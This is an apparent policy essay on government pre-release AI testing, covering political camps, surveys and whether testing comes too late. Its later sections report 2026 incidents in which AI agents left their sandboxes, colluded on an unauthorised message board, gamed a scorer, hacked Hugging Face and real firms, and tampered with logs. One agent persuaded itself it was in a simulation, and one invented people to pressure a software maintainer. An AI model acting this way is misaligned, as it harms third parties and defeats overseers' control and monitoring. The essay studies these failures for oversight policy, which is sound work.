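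Wiblin thinks testing will work only if AI development slows down. As models approach human ability, he says, companies need time to examine how the models behave and check the work they do. PauseAI would wait for an alarming test result before halting development, but Wiblin wants the slowdown first so that there is time to test. His view combines parts of the pause and conditional-scaling positions. He expects campaigners to settle on "ban superintelligence" as their slogan after the next serious incident.

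### National-lead advocates

The Trump administration has described testing mainly as a way to inform the government and help American companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to lead assessments of models' effects on national security, according to Tom's Hardware. In the same plan, it told regulators to consider using evaluations when they apply existing laws. NIST expects companies to improve their products voluntarily as a result of CAISI's newest agreements.

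The executive order of June 2026 had a similar purpose. In it, Trump promised to work with industry so that the "best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On this view, testing is useful because it helps a good model reach the market safely and helps the country prepare for a dangerous one. A developer that receives a bad result should improve its model, but the order does not require it to. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 clearly departed from this approach.

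#### The dispute over 90 days

People who wanted America to stay ahead of China disagreed about the executive order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reported that national security officials in the administration wanted up to 90 days with each new model. Some companies wanted no more than 14 days. Both sides could argue that they were protecting America's lead, because a long review might help the government find weaknesses before China exploited them but might also hold back American developers.

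Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May only hours beforehand. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which drew on the Washington Post and Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had called him to object. In Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk denies this, saying he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta says the same of Zuckerberg. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because several outlets reported his call and attributed specific objections to him.

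Sacks at first signalled that he could accept the draft. He then worried that voluntary tests would become compulsory in practice and that a future administration might abuse them. An unnamed official told Axios that the whole effort was unnecessary and that only "doomers" wanted it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the 90-day draft.

Tech Times cites an Axios source who credited Sacks with the shorter review, the voluntary framework and the wording against compulsory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, so Sacks can't have won those points by stopping the signing, though he may have won them earlier. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, made a similar point for the lobbying firm BGR Group. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump later signed nearly the same document.

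The dispute shows that a company can accept testing and still resist giving the government more time. Musk's xAI had signed an agreement to let CAISI test its models about two weeks before the cancelled ceremony. If the reports about his call are correct, Musk then objected to the terms of the new order.

#### Sponsors in Congress

Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, has supported a government testing body for several years. In February 2025 he promised to reintroduce a bill that would give the American institute a permanent legal basis. When he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released an earlier draft of their AI legislation in June 2026, he said it would promote innovation, protect Americans from new risks and keep the United States ahead. Trahan focused more on threats to safety and jobs, but she also wanted America to set the global standard.

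Their legislation now includes an emergency power to stop a model, which goes well beyond the administration's stated policy. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act goes further on testing, because it makes NSA review compulsory. A national-security purpose can therefore lead to compulsory testing as easily as to voluntary testing. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

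Safety groups have opposed parts of these packages but not their safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, but rejected its three-year ban on certain state laws. Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called such a ban a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A politician who gives up state laws to get federal safety rules could lose both groups' support, even if they favor the rules.

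### Supporters with other aims

Some organisations support testing for reasons that have little to do with the three camps. Brookings published *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a case for testing by a writer who considers human extinction by AI a speculative distraction. The commentary proposes a permanent government institute that would run voluntary tests of models and tell customers which ones they can trust, so a developer with a bad result would lose customers. NIST has done something similar for facial recognition since 2017, ranking the algorithms that companies submit by how accurately they identify different groups of people.

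This would work only if customers could see the results, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Companies may still gain some trust by taking part. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave trust as one reason for the company's agreement with CAISI, along with protection against cyberattacks and other criminal uses. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with AISI.

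Other supporters care more about speed or about harms that the institutes don't measure. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", as Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. A few days would be enough only for AISI's automated tests. Janet Vestal Kelly, of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, welcomed model vetting because it could protect children and jobs as well as the nation, but a model could pass CAISI's tests and still harm children or put people out of work.

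Carvao supports testing that is narrow, quick and run by experts. He thinks testing could expose companies to political interference if it lacks legal limits, clear standards and a right of appeal. Anthropic raised a similar concern in its framework and suggested that developers should be able to challenge an agency's decision in court.

### Where agreement ends

Suppose a government test finds that a new model can copy itself to other machines and keep running there. Under the administration's voluntary scheme, officials would warn the developer and prepare their defences, but they would need another law to stop the release. OpenAI's plan would make the test compulsory but still let the developer decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's framework could allow an agency or a court to keep the model off the market until its safeguards were good enough, and Amodei's November proposal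 might also stop further training.

PauseAI would want every country to stop developing more powerful models, because this result crosses one of its red lines. ControlAI would forbid a model with this ability. MIRI's treaty would already have made training the model illegal if it was anywhere near today's frontier.

The table gives these positions in more detail. "Unknown" means the organisation or person took no clear position on that design in the statements and documents discussed above.

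| Camp and supporter | Voluntary testing | Compulsory testing | Power to block release | Halt in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | | | | |
| PauseAI | Useful, but not enough | Yes, with shared standards | Yes, but not enough | Yes, worldwide, when a model crosses a red line |
| MIRI | Useful, but not as the main protection | Yes, during supervised training | Bans superintelligence; otherwise unknown | Yes; most limits apply whatever a test finds |
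| ControlAI | Not enough | Yes, as part of licensing | Yes | Yes, for forbidden abilities or unlicensed training |
| Future of Life Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Conditional scaling** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Takes part, but wants more | Yes | Yes; only for imminent mass harm in its October draft | Yes in Amodei's November proposal, if safeguards fall behind |
| OpenAI | Takes part | Yes, by CAISI | Not in its June plan | Unknown |
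| Google DeepMind | Takes part | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **National lead** | | | | |
| Trump administration | Yes | No | Not through testing, though it restricted Fable 5 under export law | No |
| David Sacks | Reportedly accepts a short review | No | No | Unknown |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte yes; Trahan unknown | Mainly audits instead | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency |
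| Gottheimer and Lawler | Unknown | Yes, by the NSA | Yes, until the developer acts on the findings or the deadline passes | Unknown |

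## What surveys of experts and the public measure

Organisations such as PauseAI and OpenAI publish their positions on testing, but most researchers and voters don't. Surveys of these two groups usually find large majorities in favour of testing before release. However, those majorities don't always want a government to do the testing, and some come from questions that let respondents approve every option.

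### Experts in 2023

In the spring of 2023, before either government institute existed, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what "AGI labs" should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers used "AGI labs" to mean companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 (55%) replied. Of the respondents, 25 worked at AI companies, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks or nonprofits.

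The respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", which means the lab would hire an outsider to do the testing. Of the respondents, 43 strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one disagreed. Another statement was that labs should run dangerous capability evaluations themselves, and 50 people agreed while one was unsure. None of the 50 statements proposed that a government should test a model.

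The survey statement closest to government testing was "AGI labs should notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models." While 73% of respondents agreed, only 13 people agreed strongly. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AI companies gave it an average of 0.55 and academics gave it 1.45, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. These results don't directly measure support for government testing, because a company can notify a government without giving it access to the model. Some respondents may also have disliked the proposal because they thought it was too weak.

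Respondents could agree with every practice without having to choose between them. On average, 85% agreed with each statement, and a majority agreed with 49 of the 50. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording increased agreement. For example, 92% agreed that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". A pause campaigner and a company executive could both agree with that and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause.

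### Experts in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to asking about government testing. Three of its six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The team approached 303 experts and received 76 complete replies, a response rate of 25%. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire but did not finish it.

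About 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety. The others worked on AI's effects on infrastructure, democracy or discrimination, or on its links to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only six respondents (8%) came from industry, compared with 17% of the people approached. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that academics and people at nonprofits may be more worried about AI than people in industry.

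Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts on 27 measures, including third-party audits before deployment. They explained that the auditors "could be governments or independent third parties", so an expert who trusted only AISI and one who trusted only private firms could give the same answer. Between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that such audits would reduce risk, depending on which of four kinds of risk they were considering.

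This survey also made respondents pick the ten measures that would work best together, and almost two-thirds included audits. If everyone had picked at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists, so the experts clearly preferred audits to many of the alternatives. But because they had ten choices, they could include audits without giving up much else.

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required every measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. No law requires the testing that AISI and CAISI do. In a smaller preparatory survey, one participant commented that audits are powerful only if someone defines the acceptable risk and models that fail can't be deployed. An expert with that view could rate audits highly under the main survey's assumptions and still expect little from voluntary testing.

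The experts also considered having an outside body, such as a regulator, set limits on risk or capability. A company that crossed a limit would have to halt development and deployment immediately. Between 51% and 78% of the experts thought this would be effective. Uuk and colleagues warn that such figures don't show how many experts want a measure adopted, since someone can think it would work and still consider it too costly.

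### Who the public wants to do the testing

Gallup asked American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could choose more than one. Many Americans who want testing evidently don't want the government to do it, or at least don't think of the government first. Some may have counted scientists at a government institute as independent experts.

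In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Because the question included the tradeoff with speed, the result is more informative than asking only whether safety is good. But Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the 80% can't count as support for testing before release.

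The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes several questions about testing. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The table shows the share who supported each proposal or preferred it to the alternative.

| Proposal | Who would test | Support | Opposed, or preferred the alternative | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
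|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models before release, by arrangement with companies | Government | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review before release | Not specified | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Required government review, instead of voluntary review | Government | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal review before wide release, instead of "light-touch oversight" | Not specified | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
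| A law requiring companies to conduct safety tests before release | Developer | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| A law making CAISI permanent | CAISI | 64% | 17% | 67% | 66% |

Support for testing by government experts was the lowest of the six, though a clear majority still favored it. Support for the law requiring companies to conduct tests was 12 points higher. In both cases respondents first read that critics feared slower AI development and too much government power, so the difference doesn't come from leaving these objections out of one question.

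The actual cause of the difference is less clear. The proposed law would make tests compulsory and leave companies to run them, and its supporters' argument mentioned adversaries exploiting American technology. Voters may therefore have liked the compulsion more than the choice of tester. Gallup's result also suggests this, because only 37% wanted each company to do the testing.

None of the six proposals specifies what would happen to a model that failed. The question on formal review and light-touch oversight comes closest, because it compared the review to the one new drugs go through before they reach the market. Respondents who know that regulators can reject a drug might assume officials could also block a model, while others might imagine an inspection followed by a report.

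CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, was clearer in its survey about what would follow a government inspection. It found that 78% of respondents favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. Support was 82% among Republicans and 78% among Democrats, and overall support had been 77% in 2024. So people don't necessarily object to a power to order fixes, although this one would apply after release.

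### How the alternative changes the answer

None of the pollsters asked two groups the same question about testing but mentioned a drawback to only one, so the polls can't show how much support drops when people learn that testing might delay a product. The pollsters also didn't ask how long a delay would be acceptable, which is what officials and companies were fighting over before Trump signed his executive order.

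The AI Policy Institute did ask a pair of questions that show how much the alternative matters, though they concern a ban on more powerful AI. Under the proposed ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than existing ones until further research had proved that they would be safe. The institute described the ban in almost the same words both times but changed what respondents could choose instead:

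| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Compulsory safety measures and security standards for advanced models | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The same people answered both questions, with a majority supporting a ban in the first and opposing one in the second. A pause campaigner and a developer could therefore each accurately quote a result that supports their position. Most respondents seem to have wanted some protection and to have chosen the milder form when it was offered.

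In another question, 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. This is consistent with the 21% support for a ban, because the ban would start much earlier, with any system more powerful than those in existence. However, respondents to this question could only accept or reject the statement, not choose between policies.

News reports can omit the alternative that a survey question offered. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 68% of respondents, including 76% of Democrats, would support a formal review process. That question asked people to choose between a formal review and relying mostly on companies to test their own models. When the institute simply asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review, 65% supported it, including 64% of Democrats. The article therefore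 overstates Democratic support by 12 points, though its overall figure is only 3 points higher.

### Polls on the 2026 executive order

The highest support for testing came from a poll taken before anyone knew what the executive order would contain. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans on 7 May 2026. Among the voters surveyed, 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral.

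Respondents could have had very different proposals in mind. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had compared the vetting to the approval of new drugs. The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* cited sources who said that the vetting would apply to AI companies seeking government contracts and that officials were considering making it optional even for them. The order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary and gave officials no new power to block a release. The 82% is good evidence that voters liked the idea of vetting, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen a voluntary version.

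The AI Policy Institute polled eight days after the signing, but its question on formal review described an order that White House officials were "considering". Its comparison of required and voluntary review is more useful because the voluntary option closely resembles what Trump signed. In that comparison, 65% wanted companies to be required to submit their models, while 22% preferred the voluntary option. Many of the 65% may still think voluntary testing is better than none, since 59% of respondents in the same poll supported the testing that the government was already doing by agreement with companies.

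Republican voters also preferred a mandatory scheme, even though a Republican president had chosen a voluntary one. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported a May poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In that poll, 71% preferred mandatory independent security testing, 17% thought companies should test voluntarily and 12% wanted models released without testing. Among Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% preferred required review, or 72% of those who made a choice. The two results are close, but "independent" testing in the first poll need not mean government testing.

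The president's name probably affected some answers. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 90% of Trump voters supported the White House proposal, compared with 79% of Harris voters. When the pollsters then asked whether AI systems should be evaluated for national security and for the well-being of families, without mentioning the White House, Trump and Harris voters were equally supportive. Overall, 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% wanted them for effects on children and families, which neither AISI nor CAISI was set up to test.

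### British opinion

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 2,029 people in Britain and 2,012 in the United States in December 2025, as part of a seven-country study. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal combined an aim (safety or innovation), an authority (government or technology companies) and a level (national or international). Because they varied these features, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

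Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. British and American respondents also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but across the whole study, who regulated mattered only about a quarter as much as safety did.

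This method makes respondents weigh one feature against another, which most of the American polls don't do. But the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and none included testing a model before release. The British results are therefore evidence of a general preference for safety and public authority. They don't show whether people in Britain want AISI to have legal powers, or whether they have heard of it.

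### Support by camp

None of these surveys reports how many pause advocates, conditional-scaling advocates or national-lead advocates support government testing. The researchers sorted experts by employer or field, and the pollsters sorted voters mainly by party. Neither grouping is a good substitute, because a university may employ people from all three camps, and Republicans include both David Sacks, who objected to the draft executive order, and Jay Obernolte, who wants an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

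Schuett and colleagues' survey comes closest to measuring the views of one camp, lab-engaged researchers (safety researchers who work at AI companies or test those companies' models with their consent). It reported separate scores for people at AI companies, who supported outside audits almost exactly as much as academics did. But not everyone at an AI company is a safety researcher, and the survey did not ask about government testing.

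The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about government testing and about a ban, so its poll data could show how people who favour a pause view testing. However, the institute published breakdowns only by party. Overall, 59% supported government testing and 23% opposed it, while 21% chose the ban over compulsory safety measures. With these totals, the people who chose the ban could all support testing or all oppose it.

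## The objection that testing before release comes too late

Most polls about testing ask whether someone should check a model before its release. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that advanced AI might do serious harm earlier, while its developer is still building and testing it. He contrasts it with products such as cars, where a faulty brake line threatens hardly anyone until someone drives the car on a public road. At the time he could point only to small cases, such as a game-playing program that exploited a bug to raise its score, but by July 2026 agents under test had attacked real organisations.

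### The argument

A model exists for some time before its developer sells access to it. During that time, a thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its instructions while working on the company's computers. A test at release comes too late to prevent any of this.

METR makes the argument most clearly in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, which starts with theft. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies them has the model. A developer can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop using it, but a thief can still take the weights from the developer's computers.

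A few employees could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and the public might never find out. METR's third worry is an AI agent that pursues goals nobody intended. Such an agent could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, perhaps while still in training. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses their results, and METR thinks developers of powerful AI should too.

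METR itself tests models before release, and it did not ask anyone to stop. It wrote that such testing is "likely a necessary measure" because it can prevent many harms by outsiders, but insufficient on its own. It thought developers had neglected earlier tests, security and openness about unreleased models, and it wanted more work on them. METR has kept to this position, and in September 2026 it published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

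Later in 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research took the argument further in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expect companies to keep some of their best models to themselves, possibly for as long as they use them. A model that can do the work of AI researchers would help its owner build the next one, and selling access might give away part of that advantage. If a company never released such a model, a test at release would never take place.

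Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. A company might automate its research with a model that secretly pursues its own goals, and so lose control of what it builds. Or a company might improve its AI so quickly in private that the company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices. They admit that very little is public about how companies use their own models, and that no public evidence shows whether internal models get less scrutiny.

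PauseAI also says that keeping a model off the market isn't enough. It would halt development when tests reveal certain abilities, while METR and Apollo's researchers would let development continue under earlier and stricter controls. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes a position between the two. Its *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls testing before release "necessary but not sufficient". The think tank wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build at all, and to demand safety guarantees before development begins.

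### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only its own staff could use. In one test, ExploitGym, agents had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Agents also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

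Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that OpenAI used to detect intruders. The research model did most of this.

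OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also records an outage in early July, which agents caused by compromising an internal software tool. The company had the information it needed, but its staff misjudged how serious it was.

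OpenAI may also have taught its models some of this behaviour by accident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some were rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and got full credit.

The damage was limited. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. It had to trace the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the guardrails on commercial models couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. OpenAI paused some work and delayed GPT-6 Astra, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it.

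### Accidents in tests by Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, the private testing firm, ran the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

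The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one organisation in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
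- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic saw a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. But the comparison is weak because the models faced different situations. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, which is more worrying. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

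AISI had its own accident a few days later, while comparing a new simulated network with an older one. It ran seven models on the networks 122 times in total, and in ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in their 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

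In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time.

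AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But other agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

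### What a government test could have prevented

A government test before release could not have directly prevented the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's first description of the second model as "pre-release", but OpenAI's later report described it as a model for internal research. A pre-release test would not apply to a model with no release date. Even if OpenAI had planned a launch, the breach happened while the company was still running its own tests.

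GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, and AISI tested that model too. If an earlier government test had shown that the model tended to leave its permitted area, OpenAI might have contained the next model better. This is doubtful, because OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in its own systems and let the test continue. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped either, since it excludes incidents during structured testing.

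Anthropic's breaches came from an open internet connection that neither company knew about. Checking the test environment beforehand could have prevented them, but testing the model's abilities would not have. AISI's incident is the hardest for supporters of government testing to explain away, because the government institute ran the test. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so this wasn't a pre-release test, but AISI uses similar conditions before release.

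These accidents show that testing carries its own risk. Testers remove a model's filters and tell it to attack something, and the task is sometimes so hard that breaking the rules is the easiest way to finish it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. That is somewhat reassuring about customers, but less so about anyone who steals a model's weights, because the stolen model would come without the developer's external filters.

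Giving up testing wouldn't remove the risk. OpenAI's agents learned to exploit their surroundings during training, so similar behaviour could appear in ordinary internal work, where fewer people might be looking for it. AISI also learned from its accident and kept its later supply-chain test of Astra entirely in simulation.

None of these incidents shows that an unreleased model can cause a catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take control of computers across the whole internet. The breach doesn't establish this forecast, which comes from the head of a company that sells AI, but it does show that the third danger METR describes is real, at least on a small scale. The three incidents provide much less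 evidence about theft by outsiders, and none about misuse by employees.

### Testing and forecasting earlier

The simplest remedy is to test earlier. METR asks that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before many of their staff use a model. Stix and colleagues would also test for scheming before any internal use. They want each company to have a board that supervises decisions about internal deployment and a team that enforces the rules day to day.

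Governments could make earlier testing compulsory without writing entirely new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals, and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover internal use as well as public release. A few explicitly include internal use. After its July accident, AISI wrote that it wants problems found before companies deploy more capable systems internally, but it still depends on developers to offer it those systems.

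An earlier test would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the breach happened during a test. The earlier someone tests a model, the less they know about what they have to contain. AISI has therefore begun adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic is expanding its monitoring and is checking its testing contractors more rigorously.

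Monitoring can fail too. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and Axios reports that the agents read credentials for a security tool. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect tools of this kind as critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

METR also wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, and not to train it if their safeguards would be inadequate. This is the only remedy short of a halt that could prevent a theft risk from arising at all. But forecasts can be wrong, as they were when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose above AISI's trend. Developers also can't determine how a model will behave from a forecast of its abilities. OpenAI could have predicted its research model's hacking skill perfectly and still not have known what the agents were learning from its accidental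 rewards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company should let a team of outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like that of employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He compared the evaluators to banking supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

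Anthropic committed to the idea immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to adopt it too. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

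The terms let METR publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on removing narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can object publicly without revealing the information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

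OpenAI's progress is less clear. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's commitment as a promise. The closest step OpenAI is known to have taken is letting in the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This access was useful, but it came after the breach and isn't permanent.

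A permanent team at OpenAI might have seen the June alert and disagreed with the staff who let the test continue. Its members could have warned senior managers or, under terms like Anthropic's, eventually the public, but they could not have stopped the test. Bank supervisors are usually backed by a regulator's legal powers, which METR lacks. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to admit such evaluators, and in November he included this among five principles for a law.

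Six people also can't watch everything. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks the six will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's paperwork and will still miss things. He compares the team unfavourably with the larger ones that examine big banks. He would rather have it than not, but considers it a pilot.

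For one METR study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil version of Claude and trying to work out how it could start running copies of itself without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A tester with access only to a finished model couldn't do this, because the answer depends on the company's computers, permissions and staff. The same method could expose ways for an employee to misuse a model or for someone to steal one.

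### Reports on internal models

Companies can also publish reports on the models they use internally. Stix and colleagues want companies to write something like a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Officials would then learn about a powerful model even if the company never sold it.

Anthropic has partly addressed this objection. In 2025 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in both internal and external use, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR issued two versions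 of this review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

These reports still cover models that customers could use. The harder case is a model like OpenAI's, which outsiders first heard about after it broke into another company. A report on that model would have had to mention the message board and the agents' unauthorised internet access in May. An official or researcher who read it in June might have asked why the tests were still running. But a report can contain only what the company has noticed and judged important, and OpenAI's staff didn't think the June alert was serious enough to stop the test.

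METR has also called for independent investigations after each serious incident. The Decoder reports that investigators would try to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would come too late to help the first victim, but it could protect other people later.

### A halt

A halt would prevent more of these harms than any other remedy, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist and no employee can misuse it. But a halt would do nothing about models that companies have already trained unless the companies also stopped using them and protected the weights.

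Another problem with PauseAI's version is that it relies on tests of models that already exist, and the accidents of July 2026 show that such a test can cause the harm it is meant to detect. MIRI's proposed limits on the computation used in training would avoid this problem because they apply regardless of test results, but they would also stop many models that would have been harmless.

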